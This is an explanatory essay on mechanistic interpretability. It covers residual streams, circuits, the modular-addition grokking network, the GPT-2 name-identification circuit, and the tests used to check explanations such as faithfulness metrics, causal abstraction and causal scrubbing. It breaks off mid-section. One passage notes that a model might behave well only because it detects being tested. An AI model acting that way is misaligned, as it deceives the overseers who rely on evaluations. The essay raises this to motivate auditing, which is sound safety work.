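# Full mechanistic explanation of AI behaviour as a test of alignment

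## What is inside a neural network, and what it means to reverse engineer one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs. Researchers study the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. Their most ambitious goal is a full mechanistic explanation, which would account for everything a network does by describing its algorithms and the parts that run them. Some hope that people could use such an explanation to check whether an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues what its developers intended.

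Most of this work now concerns language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all of these models use the same basic design, the transformer.

### How a language model produces a token

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). To write a paragraph, the software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

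A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The network computes the activations from the weights and a particular prompt, so they change from prompt to prompt.

Suppose the prompt is the single word "Barack". The model first looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 96). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a table of weights called the unembedding converts the list into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts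 the scores into probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If we ignore some rescaling steps, its value after n layers is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the embedding, and a and m are what the two halves of each layer add. Layers have no other channel between them. In the field's vocabulary a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the current sum by some of its weights, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its result. The formula makes it possible to ask how much each part contributed to the final scores. It does not make the parts independent, since the second layer computes a₂ from a sum that already contains a₁ and m₁.

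The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from the positions in those proportions. Different sets of weights determine which positions the head draws from and what it copies from them, so researchers can study the two separately.

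The m terms come from a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. A neuron multiplies each number in the incoming list by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. In the simplest design, its activation is that total if the total is positive, and zero otherwise. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a second set of weights and adds the results to the stream. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

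Elhage and colleagues began with models small enough to follow from end to end. A transformer with no layers goes straight from embedding to unembedding, so it can at best approximate a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention heads and no MLPs, the model becomes that table plus a large set of rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, raise or lower the probability of C". They showed how to read these rules off the weights. They left out MLPs partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, which they called a major weakness of the work.

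### A program without source code

Anyone who has a model's weights can print them all and record every activation on any prompt. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. But no programmer chose the weights. Developers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions, without specifying what algorithm the weights will end up implementing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in the introduction to its collected papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

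Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared their task to that of a programmer trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program, which is a long string of machine instructions. Chris Olah, one of the group and a co-founder of the company, spelled out the comparison in a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In his version, the weights correspond to the compiled program, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. A neuron, or a combination of neurons, corresponds to a variable.

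The comparison also gives a reason to think the task is possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, so nobody can learn what a model does by trying them all. Ordinary software also has too many possible inputs to test, but a programmer can reverse engineer it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. Olah argues that a model's weights are a finite description too, if people can learn to read them.

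Ordinary software, unlike a neural network, starts as source code in which people name the variables and divide up the work so that colleagues can follow it. In a 2023 talk to other researchers, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah pointed out that training goes directly from a goal to a set of numbers, with nothing like source code in between. Whether those numbers translate into anything as orderly as a program is therefore an empirical question. Olah's 2022 note gives some grounds for optimism. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together in memory. The arithmetic inside a neuron seems to have a similar effect, and often, though by no means always, lines up one meaningful property with one neuron.

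### Features, circuits and interventions

The vocabulary for the parts of such a translation comes largely from work on images. In *Zoom In*, an essay in the online journal *Distill*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described what they had found in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a network's overall behaviour. Olah and colleagues proposed instead to trace individual neurons and the connections between them, spending thousands of hours if necessary, much as early biologists had studied cells under microscopes.

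A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally. One well-studied example is the curve. Certain neurons in InceptionV1 activate strongly when a curved edge at a particular angle appears in one part of the picture. When researchers rotated the picture, the activation of one such neuron fell and that of the neuron for the next angle rose. They also built a curve detector by choosing all the weights themselves, according to their theory of how the originals worked, and its activations closely resembled those of the originals.

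Other neurons respond to unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For this reason, researchers often identify a feature with a weighted combination of neurons instead of a single one, and many suspect that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, a hypothesis called superposition.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining features that represent windows and wheels. Its incoming weights are strongly positive for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. Researchers can interpret a weight as a step in this computation only once they know what the neurons at both ends represent.

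Language models have circuits too, and a much-studied one involves induction heads. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". An attention head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. At the final "A", a head in a later layer gives most of its attention to positions that follow an "A". Those positions hold a "B", which the head copies as the prediction. The later head needs the earlier one's output, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers of attention.

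Researchers test whether a head does this job with an intervention, in which they change or remove an internal activation and measure the effect on the output. Here they would run the prompt once and note the probability of "B", then run it again with the head's output set to zero. A sharp drop is evidence that the head contributed to the prediction. No drop is harder to interpret, because the head may be irrelevant or other parts of the network may have compensated for its loss. Either result is more informative than observing that the head is active whenever text repeats itself, which is only a correlation.

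Removing an activation in this way is called ablation. In patching, researchers replace the activation with one recorded on a different prompt, and in steering, they add a chosen feature to the stream and observe how the output changes. Researchers can also change the weights themselves. Olah and colleagues thought this made it possible to prove claims about circuits wrong, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

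### Why "mechanistic"

Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distance himself from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Most interpretability research on images relied on them in the late 2010s, but they had a poor reputation. A saliency map might show that a classifier's answer depended on a dog's ears, but not how the network got from ears to "dog", and several studies had found such maps unreliable. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a term that would persuade people like this colleague to take a second look. When he started the interpretability team at OpenAI, he used "mechanistic" for the goal of understanding "how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms", as Saphra and Wiegreffe document.

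The term has since spread well beyond that goal. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses. The strictest covers only research that identifies causes inside the network, and a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. The other two have more to do with people than with methods. One covers work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through worries about AI risk, and the other covers all interpretability research. They also point out that computational linguists had been relating the behaviour of language models to their internal parts since about 2016, with many of the same methods but without the name. A full explanation of a network must meet the strictest definition, because an account that cannot predict the result of an intervention has not identified what produces the output.

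### Three aims

Researchers who accept the strict definition still differ in how much they want to explain. The most modest aim is to explain one behaviour, such as how a model continues a repeated sequence. Even this can be demanding, because some researchers require an unbroken causal path from input to output. Induction heads are only part of an explanation by that standard. A full one would also show how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from the copied information to the final prediction. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token and have trouble with behaviour that spans many tokens.

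Explaining a whole model is a much stronger aim than explaining one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes it as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, programmers' informal notation for algorithms. A perfect account of how a model continues repeated text doesn't show what else the model can do. To establish that a network contains no other mechanism of a given kind, researchers have to account for all of it. Olah has guessed that reverse engineering any interesting network would be harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. His proposed strategy is to understand small portions rigorously and gradually expand them. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues judged that they were still "a very long way" from doing this for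 large models. The field has since divided between researchers who still pursue complete understanding and those who prefer partial methods they can use now.

The most ambitious aim is to use such an explanation to certify that a model is aligned. Aligned here means that what the model aims at or reliably does matches what its developers intend, so a model could be aligned with developers whose goals are bad. Pseudocode would not be enough for certification, because someone would still have to judge whether the algorithms in the network amount to pursuing the intended goals and no others. The case for attempting certification is that a model may behave well in every test either because it has the intended goals or because it can tell when it is being tested, and its outputs alone may not reveal which. A complete account of its computation would include whatever makes the difference, and people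 could look for it there before the model is in a position to do harm.

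## Physical process, algorithm and purpose: three levels of explanation

Suppose someone asks a language model for 60 + 70 and it answers "130". There are several true explanations for this. One lists all the arithmetic that led from the prompt to the output. Another describes the method of adding numbers that this arithmetic carries out. A third is that 130 is the correct sum and developers trained the model to give correct answers. All three explain the same act, but they let a person predict or check different things. An act here means anything an AI system does, from producing one token to taking a long series of steps with tools.

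### Marr's three levels

David Marr gave the standard way of separating these levels of explanation in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*. Marr was a neuroscientist who had become dissatisfied with the study of single brain cells. If physiologists found a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, they would know that the cell existed, but not how the brain produces its response from the activity of other cells, or why. Marr thought that someone who knew the answers should be able to program a computer to recognise the grandmother, and finding the cell would not help anyone do that.

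His example of a better explanation was a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because the rules people accept for combining prices are the rules of addition (buying nothing, for instance, should cost nothing). The second level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, gives the method of adding the last digits first and carrying when the total exceeds 9. A register that stored numbers in binary would need a different rule for carrying. The third level is the physical one of wires and transistors, though a register made of gears could follow the same steps.

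In a neural network, the physical level consists of the multiplications and additions and the chips that perform them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers already know essentially everything about this level. They lack an explanation at the middle level, the algorithm, which mechanistic interpretability tries to supply. Marr's top level concerns why a computation suits a task, which is a separate question from whether a network has goals of its own.

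### What makes an account mechanistic

Philosophers of science have tried to define what separates a mechanistic explanation from a description. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. In one of its examples, a neuron releases molecules, which drift across a small gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, changing its voltage. If a diagram of a mechanism reads A → B → C, a complete description has to state what activity each arrow stands for. Interpretability researchers who insist on an unbroken causal path from input to output apply the same standard. Such a description also supports claims about what would have happened otherwise, for example that changing one DNA base would have produced a protein that binds more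 tightly.

Under Carl Craver's proposed test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* reports a 2017 objection that nobody can change the two independently when one is inside the other. In reply, *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021) treats the test as a guide to what evidence to collect, and holds that a part belongs if it lies causally between the start of the process and its end. Researchers can collect half of this evidence by ablating an attention head and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. For the other half, they can switch between prompts that do and do not call for the behaviour, and check whether the head's activity changes.

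Mechanisms also contain smaller mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single step in an account of a reflex, but it is itself explained by channels in the cell's membrane. These levels are related as part to whole, but Marr's levels are not. Carrying a digit, for example, is something a cash register's gears do together, not another component of the machine.

### A printout of every multiplication

A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about that many multiplications per token. If the software running it printed every multiplication behind one answer, one per line and 50 lines to a page, the first token alone would take two billion pages. The printout would be exact and complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. Every network has one for every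 input, but they do not consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

Changing a word in the prompt changes its embedding and most of the numbers that depend on it, and the old printout doesn't contain the new numbers. A reader who also had the weights could calculate the new numbers by hand, but this would just be a slow way of running the model. The printout also doesn't show which multiplications mattered, and millions of them might cancel out.

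Suppose somebody studied the pages and found that the model was doing long addition, with one group of neurons adding digits and another handling the carrying. This account fits in a few lines and covers every pair of numbers. A reader could use it to predict the next answer without working through the model's calculations. It would also predict that, with the carrying neurons switched off, the model would still get 60 + 17 right but fail on 65 + 17.

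Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the connection between brevity and understanding from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On this view, people understand a set of observations when they have a shorter description from which they can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. Brevity alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the document it encodes but much harder to read.

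Some networks may have no short explanation. A network could work as a lookup table that stores a separate answer for each input, with no pattern among the answers. Its algorithm is easy to state (find the row and read out the entry), but nobody could use it to predict an output without the table. If the table has 12,769 rows, each with a random number from 0 to 112, describing it will typically take about 87,000 bits, whatever the encoding.

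If the entries in a lookup table happen to be correct sums, "it adds" is a short and true description at Marr's top level. But nothing in the mechanism connects one row with the next, so someone who had checked every row except the last would have no mechanistic reason to trust the last one. Language models presumably contain some parts like this, because no rule leads from the name of a country to its capital. A full explanation of those parts would have to list what they store.

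### A network that adds by rotation

Researchers have an account of one small transformer at all three levels. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17. The network had one layer, with 4 attention heads, 512 neurons and a little over 200,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

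The top level held no surprises, since the researchers had chosen the task. The algorithm was less obvious. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 where necessary, but the network turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents the number a as k × a steps around a circle of 113 steps. If w = 2πk/113, the angle is wa, and the network stores it as a cosine and a sine. It then combines the angles for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

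cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every candidate answer c from 0 to 112 with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the starting point.

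Take 60 + 70 with k = 14. The number 60 becomes 14 × 60 = 840 steps, or seven full turns and 49 steps. The number 70 becomes eight full turns and 76 steps. Together the remainders make 125 steps, one full turn and 12 steps, which is also where 17 ends up (14 × 17 = 238, two full turns and 12 steps). In cosines and sines, the first identity gives

(−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786

which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn. The candidate 17 therefore scores 1. Unfortunately 25 scores 0.998, because it lands only one step away. The network gets round this by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. With equal weights, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

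Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significant in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, with an error of under 0.55%. These weights pick out ten combinations of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in these combinations.

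These patterns could still have been a by-product of some other computation, so the researchers tested this by changing the network's computation. The table below gives the network's loss, a measure of its error, after each change. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas in one frequency | 0.00000025 |
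| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything outside the five frequencies made the network slightly more accurate, so the parts of the scores that the explanation leaves out do not seem to have helped.

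Earlier in training, the same network had behaved more like a lookup table. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorised the training pairs but did badly on unseen pairs. Its loss on both groups stayed flat for the next 8,000 passes, while inside the network the rotation algorithm was gradually replacing the memorised answers, even on the training pairs. The network became accurate on unseen pairs only when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the remaining memorisation. Researchers call this delayed, sudden improvement grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes it as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. For thousands of passes, measurements of the internals revealed a change that accuracy did not, but the researchers knew what to measure only because they had already reverse engineered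 the finished network.

This was an early success on a toy task. It took a great deal of manual work on a network with a single job, and Nanda and colleagues noted that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Even in this network, 79 of the 512 neurons did not closely fit a formula in one frequency. The result has held up in similar settings. Nanda and colleagues found much the same algorithm in networks with other depths and other prime numbers, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports related structure in an image generator that adds numbers presented as pictures. Other solutions are possible. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn a method that does not depend on these identities.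 The algorithm also does not extend directly to other operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies a wider family of them, calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task".

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Complete access to a system's internals doesn't guarantee a result like this. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring well enough to simulate all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulation and could record or alter anything in it. Engineers already understand the chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could compare their findings with the truth.

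They began with the equivalent of brain lesions, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 were each necessary for exactly one game. These transistors belong to simple components such as adders, and testing other games would probably give a different pattern, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

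The other methods also found real patterns that were hard to interpret. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their wiring produced several types, though the chip physically has only one. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen but did not directly set it. Average activity across regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms that were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly identified some connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct but explained little about how the chip processes information.

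An electrical engineer would explain the chip as a hierarchy. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up a unit that does arithmetic on instructions from memory. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, and Jonas and Kording give several reasons. Starting a game involves many computations at once, so a lesion affects all of them. Most of the methods were not designed to look for a hierarchy. Jonas and Kording also started without hypotheses about the chip's parts, and could have searched for adders if they had known that microprocessors contain them.

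Nanda and colleagues were better placed in each of these respects. Their network performed one known computation, and they had a specific algorithm in mind by the time they ran their ablations. They also removed frequencies, which are spread over many neurons, rather than individual neurons. Silencing neurons one at a time might well have produced a list much like the one for the transistors. A language model in ordinary use is closer to the chip, since it does many things at once and nobody has a list of the algorithms to look for. The comparison has limits, because the games are programs that the chip reads from memory, so no study of the transistors alone could fully explain *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also used methods that were already standard in neuroscience and thought newer ones might do better.

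### How much detail is enough

Repairing a chip and programming it require different descriptions of it, and both descriptions can be correct. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the same is true of neural networks. They criticise the common assumption that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. In their view, researchers should judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose, and the best division for controlling outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. They also object to treating the study of behaviour as a rival to the study of mechanisms. If a model failed only on sums that involve carrying, researchers would have a strong hint about its algorithm before they looked inside.

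Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more willing to speak of a single right answer. They hold that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at every layer, not just the final output. They argue that it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted all those activations and yet was badly wrong. This is a good reason to think that such an explanation is roughly true, but a weaker reason to think that there is only one, since two descriptions at different levels of detail could both predict the activations well.

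The two positions differ little in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what its reader already understands and wants to do. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour requires a precise one. In the modular addition network, the rotation formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. The unexplained 5% is harmless because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs and see that it answers correctly. Nobody can test a language model on every possible input, so an unexplained 5% could contain the rare behaviour that an auditor most wants to rule out.

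They also point out that these explanations cover only the model. The behaviour people care about comes from the larger system around it, which may call tools and run several models together. A complete account of the model could still leave much of the system's behaviour unexplained.

Even a precise and complete algorithm is useful only if people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand at least whatever is important to a network's behaviour. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on concepts that no human could learn, however good the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for it, but they think the field depends on at least a weak version of it. The modular addition network is only slight evidence for the conjecture, because it uses identities that mathematicians had known for centuries.

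## How an explanation is tested, and whether only one can pass

Researchers can't check an explanation of part of a language model on every possible input, so they need other tests. In most of these, they remove parts of the model or swap activations between prompts, then check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Even some of the best-known explanations have failed such tests in part. A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because very different explanations of the same network sometimes all pass.

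### A circuit that picks the right name

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it does this. They generated similar sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

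A person could solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does much the same with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record at each position which token came just before |
| Induction heads | Use that record to detect that "John" is a repeat |
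| Duplicate token heads | Detect the repeat directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Pass this information to the end of the prompt, so that later heads attend less to "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

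They found these heads by working backwards from the output. At each step they used path patching to look for heads that directly influenced the ones they had already found. This form of patching changes what one part of the model passes to another and leaves its other connections alone. They then checked each head's supposed role separately. For the three name movers, for example, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

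Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup heads. When they removed all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. They suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Someone who had run only this test might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

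### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes the computation the network actually performs. Wang and colleagues made this measurable and added two further criteria. In their notation, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average score difference between the two names. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next, and removes the information about which name appears twice. C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K removed in the same way, and M∖K is the whole model without K.

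**Faithfulness** requires the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. The circuit's score differed from the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the behaviour. Faithfulness is a weaker requirement than its name suggests because it compares only outputs. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit, even though it omits the backup and negative heads, which affect the output.

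**Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. This criterion exposes mechanisms that the explanation has missed. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with just one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if researchers removed that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would stop working while the model would still produce the answer.

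Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The circuit did well when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. Then they searched for the most damaging sets, adding one element at a time, and found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the sets had in common. The explanation is therefore incomplete by the researchers' own standard.

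**Minimality** requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary heads. The whole model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, but it explains nothing. For every head v in the circuit C, there must be a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. This means that removing v after removing K changes the score substantially. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the model's score.

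### What the circuit left out

The circuit consists only of attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running and did not study what those layers contributed. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. The full computation therefore depends on parts that the explanation does not describe.

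The explanation helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two names and John's gift. Both names then appeared twice, and the model ranked the wrong one higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

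*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) cast doubt on the 87% figure by repeating the test with small changes in method. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of specific connections between heads but had tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave much higher figures than taking a percentage of the averages.

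Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores are divided by the full model's score difference, which inflates them when that difference is close to zero. So the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain a particular act.

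Some of this variation reflects real differences in what the tests measure. Setting the other heads to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit must also compute this to pass. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer that researchers had built from a known program for calculating what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The program uses one connection only for the position of each token. Patching that connection from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the test, even when the program is fully known. An earlier study had found that three automatic methods for discovering circuits failed to recover the correct one in such models. All three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues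 used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

The three criteria concern which parts of a model matter. They do not directly test claims about what each part represents, such as the claim that the S-inhibition heads carry information about where the repeated name first appeared. Many researchers test such claims using causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a network correctly if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes this approach as a common foundation for the field. The procedure has four steps.

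1. Propose an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable. For the GPT-2 sentences, the variable could be "order", which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two names introduced. The algorithm then outputs the other name.
2. Choose a map from the variable to a part of the network. Here, "order" might correspond to the combined output of the four S-inhibition heads at the last token.
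3. Take two prompts, a base and a source. Let the base be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the second name repeats, and the source "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice handed a ball to", where the first one does. Run the algorithm on the base, but give "order" the value it has for the source. The algorithm now treats Mary as the repeated name and outputs "John".
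4. Do the same to the network. Record the activations of the chosen part on the source, insert them while the network processes the base, and see whether it also outputs "John".

If it does, this is quite strong evidence for the map, because "John" is the wrong answer to the base prompt and does not occur in the source at all. Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of prompts and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

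accuracy = (pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

A score of 1 means that they always agree. A score of 0.5 would be worthless in this example, because half of all random pairs have the same order. The answer should not change for those pairs, so a map to an irrelevant part of a model that solves the task would get all of them right.

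The map can match a variable in the algorithm to a pattern spread over many neurons, as well as to whole heads or neurons. In a common version called distributed alignment search, researchers fix the algorithm and train a rotation of a layer's activations so that one group of the rotated coordinates behaves like the variable. This training searches for whichever map makes the algorithm fit best.

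Geiger and colleagues show that many other methods, including patching, ablation and steering, are special cases of the same framework. They also extend it to approximate matches, so faithfulness becomes a matter of degree. They think claims about neural networks can meet a higher standard than claims about the weather or the economy, because researchers can measure and change every variable in a network exactly.

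### Causal scrubbing

In a swap test, researchers change a variable and check whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, mainly tests predictions that the output will stay the same. Researchers first state which properties of the input matter to each part of the model. They then replace each part's activation with one from a randomly chosen prompt that shares those properties. For parts that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as before.

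Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the order of the names. Scrubbing could then replace their output with output from any sentence that has the same order, whatever the names. But Wang and colleagues found that these heads also carry the identity of the repeated name, which has a smaller effect. After scrubbing, the heads would signal "avoid Bob" in a sentence about John, and the model should favour "Mary" less strongly. The swap test might miss this if "Mary" were still the model's top answer.

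Scrubbing is also stricter because it tests all the claims in a hypothesis at once, including the claims that everything else is irrelevant. It follows each path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical. In a 12-layer model, information can go through or around each of 24 blocks, which makes nearly 17 million paths even without counting attention heads separately. However, the hypothesis that every part depends on every detail of the input passes automatically, because each activation can then be replaced only by itself. A good result therefore means little unless the hypothesis also rules out a lot.

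### Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

Researchers often summarise such tests as the share of the model's performance that survives when only the explained part of the computation remains. If L stands for loss, the usual formula is

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_explanation) / (L_baseline − L_model)

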